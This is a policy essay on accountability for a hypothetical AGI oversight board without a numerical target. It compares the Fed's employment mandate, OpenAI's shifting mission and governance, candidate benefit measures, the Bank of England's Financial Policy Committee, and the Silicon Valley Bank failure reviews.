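A project could keep its incident count at zero by never releasing anything, but then nobody would benefit from its work. The benefit mandate exists partly to prevent that, and it also concerns who gains from what the project does release. The closest precedent is the Federal Reserve, which must pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, and which has a numerical target for prices but declines to set one for employment.

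### The Fed's missing number

The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) defines maximum employment as the highest level of employment the economy can sustain while prices stay stable. The Fed's interest rate committee says it sets no figure for that level because nobody can measure it directly and it changes over time, mainly for reasons other than interest rates. Inflation can have a target because monetary policy largely determines it in the long run.

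The St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026) explains why maximum employment is hard to measure. People retire, study or stay at home for reasons the Fed can't influence. The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. The ideal rate isn't zero, because finding work takes time. So the committee looks at unemployment, payrolls, job vacancies and other indicators, and makes what Fernando Martin, an economist at the bank, calls "a judgment call".

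Experience supports the committee's caution. In January 2012 most of its members expected long-run unemployment of between 5.2% and 6.0%. By late 2019 unemployment had fallen to 3.5%, and inflation was still below 2%. If Congress had written 5.6% into law in 2012, the Fed would have had a duty to stop that fall, and doing so would have kept more than three million Americans out of work for no gain.

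In the Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978, Congress gave the government as a whole a goal of 4% unemployment for 1983. Unemployment averaged 9.6% that year, partly because the Fed had raised interest rates steeply to bring inflation down, and no single official was accountable for missing the goal.

Congress now judges the Fed on employment through its twice-yearly reports and its chair's testimony. Members can look up the monthly unemployment rate and ask why it has risen. But the chair isn't required to explain himself when unemployment reaches any particular rate, and he can often fairly reply that interest rates weren't the cause.

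The Fed can also change how much it emphasises employment without asking Congress. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2025) no longer calls maximum employment a "broad-based and inclusive goal", as it did until August 2025. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, was sceptical of that phrase. Wong and Woods (2026) reported in *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh isn't as focused on employment* that the committee's announcement after his first meeting, in June, mentioned the dual mandate but no longer referred explicitly to maximum employment. Prioritising inflation was defensible because it was well above target. But Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, told Wong and Woods that nobody knows what Warsh would want if the job market weakened.

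### Putting $100 billion on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a numerical test for AGI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for commercial rights to its technology, but those rights would end when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this clause through the companies' announcements. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition the two companies could dispute for years. According to documents that *The Information* reported on in December 2024, they agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

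The figure made sense in a contract because it kept Microsoft and the other early investors from losing the technology before it could repay them. It is a poor measure of benefit to anyone else. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. At that rate, $100 billion of profit would imply about $4.5 trillion of total value. A monopoly that kept half the value would make the same profit after creating only $200 billion.

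In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft kept its exclusive rights "until Artificial General Intelligence" (Microsoft, 2025). On 27 April 2026 OpenAI announced new terms. It would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence, no longer exclusive, would run until 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

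Within three years, the companies had replaced a profit figure with a panel, and then the panel with fixed dates. Fixed dates suit two businesses that want to know who gets paid and when, but a legislature can't rely on them because it wants to know whether the public has gained anything by 2030.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's wording has become less specific about who should benefit. In an early filing as a charity, OpenAI (2017) said it wanted to spread the benefits of AI as widely and evenly as possible. In its tax form for 2022, it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*. In the form it filed in late 2025, it says only that it will ensure AGI "benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission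 in nine filings.

OpenAI's charter still covers safety and the broad distribution of benefits, so the company hasn't renounced either. But a legislature that copied the current mission into a remit would get very little from it. If AGI made everyone on Earth one dollar richer and OpenAI's shareholders a trillion dollars richer, it would have benefited all of humanity without spreading the benefits evenly.

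OpenAI took on firmer duties in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The original charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and appoints its directors. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that these directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the original plan, considers this the most important of 20 concessions that the California and Delaware attorneys general secured. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) also wanted the safety mission to come before financial interests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the charity's Safety and Security Committee can stop a product release, but also quoted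 a critic named Weissman, who called the charity's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

These rules rank the mission above profit, but they don't rank safety above benefit. The mission is about benefit, so a director who believed an early release would cure diseases could vote for it without breaking the rule on safety decisions.

For other decisions, Delaware law tells directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a report on how well it has promoted that benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the report must set these out along with the facts and an assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter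 or bylaws require it. An equivalent arrangement for inflation would let the Monetary Policy Committee choose its own price index and target, then report on its performance to the Bank's shareholders every two years.

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in an unlisted company those suing must together hold 2% of the shares, a stake worth $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. The attorneys general can enforce their own conditions. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, members of the charity's board must report to them on the mission twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. These meetings resemble the Fed chair's testimony, but they have no equivalent of the public employment figures that the testimony starts from.

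Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged OpenAI to use its new charter to explain what benefiting all of humanity means. A measure of that benefit would have to start from such an explanation.

### Five candidate measures

Median household income, the income of the household in the middle, is the most obvious candidate. The US Census Bureau publishes it once a year. After inflation, it fell by 2.3% in 2022 and rose by 4.0% in 2023, for reasons that had little to do with AI. If one project's models had added 1%, nobody could have detected that without a similar population that didn't use them. The median also doesn't reflect what happens to the poorest households. If five households earn $20,000, $30,000, $50,000, $80,000 and $200,000, and the two poorest lose half their income while the middle one gains $1,000, the median rises by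 2%.

Unemployment is reported monthly, but changes in it are just as hard to attribute. New York's legislature tried to address this with a bill it passed in June 2026, which was still awaiting the governor's signature in July. Under the bill, companies with more than 50 staff would estimate how many workers they had displaced or hired "due in whole or in part" to AI, as the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) explains. A company that loses a big customer, buys an AI system and cuts 100 jobs in the same month could justify reporting 100 displaced workers or none. An employer may also prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI rather than that its sales are falling. Even honest reports wouldn't identify whose model displaced the workers.

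Less work isn't obviously bad, either. According to *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026), OpenAI wants governments to back trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. If those trials spread, people would work fewer hours and might be better off.

Health is more promising, at least for individual treatments. Life expectancy wouldn't work as the measure because it also reflects changes unrelated to AI. In the United States it rose by almost a year in 2023, largely because fewer people died of Covid-19 and overdoses. But a randomised trial can show what a single medicine does, and health economists already measure such results in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year of illness as less. A board could add up the years gained from medicines that its project helped to discover, though somebody would have to decide how much of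 the credit belonged to the AI and how much to the chemists and trial doctors. New medicines also often take more than ten years to reach patients, by which time the board members who approved the model would have left.

Access is much easier to count. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, according to figures Cabili cites, and OpenAI could report the number every day. But the count gives the same weight to someone who uses a free version to write a birthday message and someone who uses the best model to diagnose a rare disease. An access target would also penalize caution. OpenAI reduced access when it restricted Astra's hacking abilities, and it was probably right to do so.

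That leaves the share of the gains that a project pays out. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits that were large relative to the world economy. Accountants could check whether a company had kept this promise, although companies are good at moving profits around. The bigger problem is that if most of an innovation's value reaches the public through low prices, as Nordhaus estimated, a project that sold its models at cost might do more good than any other and pay out nothing.

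| | Who produces the figure | Can anyone trace it to one project? | What the measure takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Median income** | Government statisticians, yearly | No | Only the middle household counts |
| **Unemployment** | Government statisticians, monthly | No | Less paid work is worse |
| **Health** | Trial researchers, years later | Partly, for a single medicine | A healthy year is worth the same to everyone |
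| **Access** | The project, daily | Yes | All use is equally valuable |
| **Share paid out** | The project and its auditors, yearly | Yes | Lower prices don't count |

The two measures that anyone could trace to a project come from its own records and are the furthest from what the public wants.

### Aid that switches on by itself

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a different use for economic numbers, which was to trigger government aid. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* include cash payments, training and wage insurance (which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job) that would expand automatically when disruption from AI passed "defined thresholds". As Cabili describes it, the government wouldn't need a new law each time, and the extra aid would wind down as the labour market recovered. OpenAI's summary doesn't specify the thresholds, and *Industrial policy for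 the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

The choice of indicator matters more than the level. A trigger based on jobs lost to AI would require attributing those losses to AI, as New York is asking employers to do, while a trigger based on total unemployment would not. Under a bill that Democratic senators introduced in October, workers wouldn't have to prove why they lost their jobs. The bill would pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice the usual maximum, once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

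The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* prefers that approach. It criticises OpenAI for also suggesting help for workers in particular industries, which it likens to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct scheme with restrictive eligibility rules. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that nobody knows which workers AI will affect, so Congress might protect junior staff and then find that mid-career staff needed the help. *Resilient by Design* proposes doing both, with insurance for workers displaced by AI and a small payment to everyone that could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy.

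Even a simple trigger can go off at the wrong time. In 2019 Sahm, the economist who worries about Warsh's silence on jobs, proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low from the previous 12 months. Unemployment rose that much in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. A false alarm like that would lead the government to send some unnecessary payments, which may be acceptable if the trigger also gets money to people quickly in a real downturn.

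A finance ministry can use these triggers to decide when to pay, but a legislature can't use them to judge whether an AGI project has served the public. A House bill described by CBS News comes closer. It would tax AI companies on the tokens their models process, at a rate that rises with unemployment, which would give them some stake in a public statistic they don't produce. But the tax would be a poor measure of a company's conduct, because the rate would also rise in an ordinary recession and would be the same for companies that took care not to displace workers and those that didn't.

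Whoever sets the trigger also needs some distance from the companies. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (Goldman, 2026), Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, calls OpenAI "the most interested party" in this debate. The Fed has a similar problem with the task force it set up in 2026 to assess how AI affects productivity and jobs. *Fed Announces Leadership, Members of Five Task Forces* (The MortgagePoint, 2026) lists its leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. They know the subject well, but they would be easy to criticize if their findings decided when AI companies had to pay.

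### Whose dollar counts

Even if a legislature knew exactly how much an AGI project had added to every household's income, it would still need to decide how to combine the gains.

Many economists think an extra dollar is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. A common way to reflect this is to weight each dollar by (1/*y*)^*ε*, where *y* is the household's income and *ε* sets how much income affects the weight. If *ε* is 0, every dollar counts the same. If it is 1.4, a dollar for a household on $25,000 counts about 18 times (8^1.4) as much as a dollar for one on $200,000.

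Suppose one way of running the project would add $10,000 to the richer household's income, and another would add $1,000 to the poorer one's. The first option is ten times better if *ε* is 0, but the second is almost twice as good if *ε* is 1.4. Changing the weight reverses the ranking even though the project's results are the same.

American governments have disagreed about this number. In November 2023 the Biden administration allowed federal agencies to weight costs and benefits by income when they assessed regulations, and suggested setting *ε* at 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to withdraw that guidance and return to the 2003 version. An AGI board whose target depended on *ε* would have had to either change its definition of benefit when the new President took office or keep enforcing the old one against the wishes of the newly elected government.

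An inflation target also depends on a choice about how to weight different people. The price index gives more weight to households that spend more, so it follows the cost of living of the better-off more closely. Few people object, because inflation rates for rich and poor households usually differ by only a percentage point or two, and a board that stabilises one roughly stabilises the other. The gains from AGI, however, might go mostly to people who own shares in a few companies or mostly to people who need cheaper medical care. Averaging the two in an index would settle a political question without a vote. For this reason, Tucker would keep big distributional choices away from unelected boards, and Alesina and Tabellini would leave politicians to compensate the losers.

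### When benefit and safety conflict

The two halves of the mandate conflict most directly over when to release a model. Suppose a new model would save 5,000 lives a month by speeding up medical research, and the safety team wants three more months for testing. The delay would lead to 15,000 deaths. Suppose the testing would also halve the chance of an accident that killed 10 million people. If that chance is 1 in 100 before the testing, halving it saves 50,000 lives on average, and the board should wait. If it is 1 in 1,000, halving it saves 5,000, and the board should release the model now.

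The release decision depends on whether the risk is above or below 3 in 1,000, and estimates of catastrophic risk can easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. A board with a benefit target would feel pressure to release anyway, because its user numbers would rise within weeks.

OpenAI plays down the conflict, arguing in a 2026 policy statement that safety "does not stand in the way of progress" and is what lets progress benefit more people. Warsh says something similar about low inflation and high employment. Both are partly right over the long run, since a serious accident would probably delay useful AI by years, just as high inflation usually ends in a recession. But when the Fed's goals do conflict, its committee considers how far inflation and employment each are from where they should be, and how long each would take to return. An AGI board couldn't do the same without knowing how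 far it was from each goal.

### Separate bodies or a ranking

Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, argued in 1952 that a government generally needs at least as many independent tools as it has targets. The Fed has two goals but one main tool, the interest rate. An AGI board responsible for both safety and benefit would be in the same position if it could only approve or refuse. Legislators could give the approval vote to a safety board and leave benefit to ministers, who have tools such as taxing AI profits, paying for access in poor areas and funding medical trials. Ministers would also answer to voters for how they distributed the benefits.

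The main objection is that a board responsible only for safety would have no reason to count the patients who died while it deliberated. Critics of drug regulators make the same complaint, since harmful medicines get news coverage and deaths from late approvals rarely do. Legislators could limit that bias by letting a minister overrule a refusal in public and with written reasons. But a government in a race with another country might overrule the board often, and the board exists largely to resist the pressure of such a race.

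Legislators could instead keep one board and rank its goals. The Bank of England Act does this by requiring the Monetary Policy Committee to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support the government's policies for growth and employment. The ranking works because the committee can use the target to judge when inflation is close enough to 2% to consider jobs. An AGI board with the same instruction would find that every release adds some risk, so a strict ranking would forbid all of them. To approve anything, it would need a level of risk that counts as safe enough, and checking a release against that level again requires a probability that nobody can yet estimate well.

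A ranking would still help without the number, because the board could no longer excuse a rushed release by citing the good the model will do. It would have to argue that the release was safe, and outsiders with access to the evidence could challenge that argument.

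## How are financial stability boards held to account without a number?

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) must help to keep the financial system stable and, "subject to that", support the government's policies for growth and employment. Parliament ranked the Monetary Policy Committee's goals in the same words, but the FPC has no figure like that committee's 2% inflation target for judging whether the system is stable enough.

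Financial stability means, roughly, that banks, markets and payment systems keep working after a shock, so that people can access their savings and companies can borrow. Maintaining it is closer to an AGI board's safety mandate than anything else insulated boards do, because in both cases disasters are rare and severe, and each tends to come from a new source.

### Why Bailey calls the contract weaker

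Andrew Bailey, as Governor, chairs both committees. His April speech at Columbia University, *Central bank independence* (Bailey, 2026), begins with what the two jobs have in common. Governments want a stable financial system, but they can be tempted to lower standards to get more lending and growth. This is time inconsistency again, so it makes sense to delegate financial stability too.

But he thinks delegating financial stability is "a less robust contract" than delegating inflation control. Financial stability is the absence of trouble across many markets at once, and it is hard to say where acceptable risk ends and danger begins. So a minister can't write down exactly what the board should deliver, and the board can't show that it has delivered it.

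The tools of financial stability policy also make it harder to defend against lobbying. The Monetary Policy Committee mostly moves one interest rate, which affects everybody a little. Financial stability policy consists of many separate rules, and each falls on a particular group, such as mortgage lenders, that knows what the rule costs it. Bailey points out that no single rule may be essential, although the set is. A lobbyist can therefore truthfully argue that the system would survive without the rule in question.

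Finally, lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when a board should be building up defences. Bailey likes to quote the economist Hyman Minsky, who wrote that people come to believe in a new era and ignore warnings that nothing basic has changed. After one such speech, someone politely suggested that he stop quoting Minsky.

In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, US regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19%. (Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.) The banks campaigned against the plan, partly through television advertisements, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision suggested 9% instead. The original proposal may have been too strict, but the pressure to weaken it came when Bailey's argument would predict. An AGI board would face this problem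 from the start, because there has been no AI catastrophe to remember.

### The value of money as an anchor

Bailey thinks it would be progress if central banks explained more openly how price stability and financial stability differ, but he prefers to look for what they share. In his view, both protect the value of money. Price stability protects its real value, meaning what a pound will buy, and financial stability protects its nominal value, so that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in any other. He hopes a common purpose would stop people from treating financial stability as a side issue or a threat to the inflation target.

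Bailey acknowledges gaps in his argument. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, and more of its agenda concerns investment funds and other non-banks than banks. Investors expect a fund's value to rise and fall, so nobody is protecting its nominal value. He argues that these firms still matter because they depend on banks for cash, and trouble can spread between the two groups. He leaves open whether sound money is enough to keep the whole system working, and says that the idea "needs to have its tyres kicked".

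In OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey’s rethink of central bank independence needs one more step*, Biagio Bossone, an adviser to central banks, accepts the idea and argues for taking it further. Accountants usually treat central bank money as the central bank's debt. Bossone says it is closer to equity, because the issuer doesn't have to redeem it for anything else. A central bank that steps in to keep deposits at face value would then be protecting a public asset rather than doing the banks a favour. In the speech *It’s all about the role of money*, Benjamin, a Bank of England official, develops a similar idea. He suggests using money's three functions, as a store of value, a unit of account and a medium of exchange, to decide how far a central bank's interventions should reach.

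Isabel Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, argues in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* (2026) that financial deregulation can leave the system so fragile that a central bank has to put financial stability ahead of price stability. Her warning helps Bailey's case, though she wasn't replying to him. If she is right, weak accountability for financial stability, which has no numerical target, can eventually damage a central bank's ability to meet its inflation target.

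These arguments give legislators better reasons to let a central bank do the job, but they don't help them judge how well it is doing. A pound in a British bank account is worth a pound every day until the bank fails, so a measure based on nominal value would show no problem throughout the build-up to a crisis.

Carolyn Wilkins compared the two mandates at a conference in May, in *Central Bank Independence* (2026). She is an outside member of the FPC but was speaking for herself.

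| | Monetary policy | Financial stability |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Clear and more or less measurable | Several goals, stated as probabilities; success often means that something didn't happen |
| **Feedback** | Delayed, but new inflation data arrive often | Losses may surface years later, which tempts supervisors to go easy on banks |
| **Tools** | A simple interest rate, though bond buying can stray into the government's territory | Detailed legal rules that influence who gets credit |

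The slow feedback matters most for accountability, because a supervisor who is lenient with a weak bank today may well have changed jobs by the time it fails. Wilkins still thinks independence has to come with "hard accountability". To remedy weak checks after the event, she proposes external, independent review, with the lessons published.

### How Parliament checks the committee

Parliament defined the FPC's powers much more precisely than its purpose. The *Financial Services Act 2012* lets the committee give binding directions to the two regulators that supervise British banks and financial firms, but only to use tools that the Treasury has listed and both Houses of Parliament have approved. In an emergency the Treasury can add a tool immediately, but it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. The committee can't single out a firm. It must publish its reasoning for each direction,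 with an estimate of costs and benefits where practicable, and review each direction every year.

The approved tools cover extra capital against particular kinds of lending, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, and limits on mortgages relative to a home's value or the borrower's income. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the committee had never used the tool for particular kinds of lending or the mortgage limits. It usually makes recommendations instead, which the two regulators must follow unless they explain why not. In 2014, for example, it recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of their new mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above.

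Each year the Chancellor sends the committee a remit letter. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), which Rachel Reeves sent in November, covers private markets, cyber attacks, AI, climate change, home ownership and the international competitiveness of British finance. The committee must answer every recommendation in writing, saying that it has acted, that it intends to act or why it won't.

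The committee does respond under this duty. Reeves's letter the year before, *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee*, asked how finance could do more for economic growth. The committee's December 2025 stability report identified several obstacles, including the difficulty fast-growing companies have raising larger sums in Britain.

The same exchange of letters also shows the duty's limits. Bailey (2025) replied for the committee on 19 December. By then the committee had cut its benchmark for bank capital from about 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily, and moved its main stress test from every year to every two years. It had also relaxed its mortgage limit, so that nine lenders with about 40% of the market no longer had to stay below 15% individually. All three changes suited a government that wanted more lending, and Bailey also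 wrote that risks to financial stability had increased during 2025.

The committee's stated reasons were that some banks had become less important to the system, that banks would measure risk better under new rules, and that going much lower could significantly reduce long-run output. It also has a separate buffer for changing conditions, so the benchmark needn't rise whenever risks do. An MP can understand all this and still not know whether the committee weighed the evidence well or gave in to pressure.

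The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) publishes a record within six weeks of each meeting, but the law doesn't require the record to name individual members. The chair must seek consensus, and Bennett and colleagues found that the committee had never needed a vote. The FPC says it would publish members' votes if it held one. By contrast, when the Monetary Policy Committee splits eight to one, the public knows who disagreed and can later see who was right. One of the FPC's priorities for 2026–2029, listed on the Bank's website, is to "enhance surveillance of financial stability risks", and it will be hard to say in 2029 whether the committee has done so.

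The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) publishes a stability report twice a year. After each report, the Chancellor must meet the Governor, and FPC members give evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee. In September 2022, British government bond prices fell so fast that pension funds using borrowed money had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On the FPC's recommendation, the Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop this cycle. Within about a week, a deputy governor had sent the Treasury Committee a detailed account, explaining that the four-day rise in long-term bond yields had been more than twice the largest since 2000.

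### Three attempts at a number

Bennett and colleagues say that no set of indicators can be a perfect guide, because the links between firms are complex, the system keeps changing and risks take time to show. Still, central banks and economists have developed several numbers, three of which could plausibly serve as a target.

The best known is the bank stress test, which estimates how much capital a bank would have left after an imaginary disaster. The FPC helps design the scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. For the main tests, banks submit projections of their losses, which the Bank of England combines with its own estimates. Suppose a bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14%. In the scenario it loses £7 billion on loans and earns £3.5 billion, which leaves £10.5 billion of capital. Its risk-weighted assets grow to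 £105 billion because its remaining loans have become riskier, so the ratio falls to 10%. If the pass mark is 7%, the bank passes. If its loan losses were 50% larger, the ratio would be 6.7% and the bank would fail the test.

The result therefore depends on how severe a scenario the FPC chooses. If passing were the target, the committee could meet it by choosing a milder recession, and banks could meet it by buying assets that do well in the scenario. A stress test is more useful as a yardstick for real shocks. In April 2026, after the war with Iran had disrupted energy supplies, the Bank of England (2026) reported that moves in energy and financial markets had been smaller than those in its 2025 test.

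Stress tests have missed serious failures. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed a European test, and three months later governments had to rescue it. The test measured whether Dexia had enough capital, but its immediate problem was that other institutions had stopped lending to it. British bank tests missed the 2022 bond crisis because the trouble started in pension funds. The Bank of England has since run an exercise covering banks and non-banks together, and a second one, on private markets, is due to finish in 2027.

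The credit-to-GDP gap is based on the observation that banking crises often follow lending booms. Statisticians add up what households and companies owe, divide it by the past year's GDP and subtract a slow-moving trend. If debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a formula that turns the gap into a guide for the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and regulators release in bad ones. The guide is zero up to a gap of 2 points, then rises steadily to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. For a gap of 6 points, the guide is 2.5 × (6 − 2)/8, or 1.25%.

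The weak point is the trend, which is high after a long boom and makes ordinary lending look low for years. Britain's gap was below zero throughout the late 2010s, so the guide was zero. The FPC set a buffer of 1% anyway and announced a rise to 2%. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, it cut the buffer to zero so that banks could keep lending, which it could not have done if it had treated the gap as a target.

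The gap can also rise without any new lending. If debt is at its trend of 150% of GDP and the economy shrinks by 10%, the ratio rises to 167%, and the formula gives the maximum buffer in the middle of a recession. Estimates of the gap are also unreliable when a board needs them. The economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the trend.

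Growth-at-risk estimates how bad economic growth could be in the worst 5% of cases. An ordinary regression fits a line through the middle of past outcomes. Economists estimate growth-at-risk with a quantile regression, which counts a miss below the line 19 times as heavily as a miss above it, so that about one outcome in twenty falls below the line. Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone applied this to American data in 2019 and found that when borrowing became harder and markets more volatile, the bad outcomes got much worse while the good ones hardly changed. A central bank could report that growth-at-risk had gone from −1% to −4%, even if its main forecast had barely moved.

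Growth-at-risk comes closer than the other two measures to what the public cares about, but there is little evidence behind it. Quarterly data from 1973 to 2019 contain 188 quarters, so the worst 5% are about nine quarters, most of them from a few recessions. Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and colleagues argued in 2020 that financial data add little to forecasts of the bad outcomes beyond helping to predict average growth. The pandemic recession that year was one of the worst on record, and it didn't start in the financial system.

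Legislators couldn't check the estimate against events either. A board might report each year that growth has a 5% chance of falling below some level. If that is right and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without such a fall is 60%. If the true risk is twice as high, the chance is still 35%. The measure can also reward the wrong policy. Later work by Adrian and others found that easy credit reduces the estimated danger over the next few quarters and increases it two or three years ahead. A board with a one-year target could meet it by letting a boom continue.

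### What the reviews of Silicon Valley Bank found

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies in California, and its assets tripled in about two years to more than $200 billion. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when the authorities closed the bank. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, but two days after the closure the government guaranteed all deposits.

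On 28 April the Fed published a review of SVB's failure by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with internal documents that it normally keeps secret. Barr blamed SVB's managers first, but he also blamed the Fed. Its supervisors had been slow to recognise SVB's weaknesses, and then didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. SVB had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had been planning to downgrade its rating for interest rate risk, but the bank collapsed first.

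SVB had also improved its numbers without changing what it owned. When its own model showed that it was taking too much interest rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank.

The official stress test would have been no better. SVB wasn't due to take one until 2024, because Congress and the Fed had relaxed the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged Congress in 2015 to relax them, citing the bank's low risk. If SVB had taken the Fed's 2022 test, it would have faced a main scenario of severe recession and falling interest rates, which would have made its bonds more valuable.

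Becker lost his job and was questioned by a Senate committee, and shareholders lost nearly everything. In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors. No Fed official appears to have lost a job over the bank's failure. Barr gave up his supervision post in February 2025, but he did so to avoid a legal fight with the Trump administration.

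Congress's auditors and the Fed's inspector general carried out their own reviews and agreed with Barr that supervisors had spotted problems but failed to press the bank hard enough. Opinions differed on the effect of the looser rules. Barr thought they had contributed, along with a shift towards less assertive supervision. His predecessor, Randal Quarles, who had overseen many of the changes, rejected this. Michelle Bowman, a governor who later took over Barr's post, complained that the review was the work of a single board member. The reviewers could establish from documents what supervisors had known and done, but not what would have happened under the old rules.

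The outcome at SVB was a success by Bailey's standard of nominal value, because every depositor got the full amount. Only the reviews showed how close depositors had come to losing it.

### Which checks worked

The legal limits on the FPC's powers can be enforced without a number. Anyone can compare a direction with the list of approved tools, and a direction outside the list could be challenged in court. These limits prevent an unelected committee from taking on powers that Parliament never gave it, which was one of Tucker's worries about such bodies, but they don't prevent the committee from doing too little.

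The remit letter and the committee's reply produce useful explanations, but the Chancellor is an awkward examiner. Bailey argues for insulation because governments are tempted to trade stability for growth. A committee that holds firm can therefore expect harder questions from the Treasury than one that gives way.

Publication deadlines have turned out to be a weak check. The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Treasury to publish a record of each meeting between the Chancellor and the Governor within six weeks. HM Treasury's *Meeting minutes* (2026), which cover their 26 February discussion of the December stability report, came out on 16 July, 14 weeks late. The Act lets the Treasury hold back some information, which may explain the delay. By the time the minutes appeared, the war with Iran, which began two days after the meeting, had made much of the discussion out of date. By contrast,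 traders would notice a late inflation figure within minutes.

Parliamentary hearings work better when something has gone wrong. After the 2022 bond crisis, MPs could ask what the Financial Policy Committee had known about pension funds, and the committee had to explain its earlier work on them. In quiet years, MPs rely mostly on the committee's own account. In a September speech, *The institutional form of independent central banks*, Bailey (2026) rests the Bank's legitimacy on explaining itself to the Treasury Committee. He notes that some critics think central banks are too close to the financial industry, while the industry complains that regulation has gone too far. He admits that being attacked from both sides doesn't prove the Bank right. Without a number, MPs have no quick way to tell which critics have the better case.

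Independent review revealed the most, because the reviewers could read the supervisors' files. But this kind of review depends on a failure that people can recover from, and it came too late to save SVB, whose collapse cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion at the first estimate. Wilkins's external reviews would be more useful if some of them happened before anything failed. An outsider who had read the Fed's file on SVB in late 2022 would have found a fast-growing bank with a long list of unresolved warnings.

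## What accountability could an AGI board have without a single number?

The Fed's supervisors recorded their warnings about Silicon Valley Bank, but nobody independent read them until the bank had failed. To hold an AGI board accountable, legislators need to ensure that the board keeps a record of warnings, that an outsider reads it in time, and that the board can't ignore the outsider's findings.

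### Reasons and dissents

A remit could require the board to publish its reasons for every decision, with each member's vote and any dissent. An MP could then see which risks the board had considered and which members thought it had misjudged them. After an accident, she could check whether anyone had predicted it.

Publication also changes how a committee behaves. In 1993 members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee learned that the Fed had kept near-complete transcripts of their meetings, which it then agreed to publish after five years. In a 2018 paper, the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after this change. Less experienced members came better prepared and cited more figures afterwards, but also took less part in debate and kept closer to the chairman's themes. The economists thought the benefits outweighed the harms.

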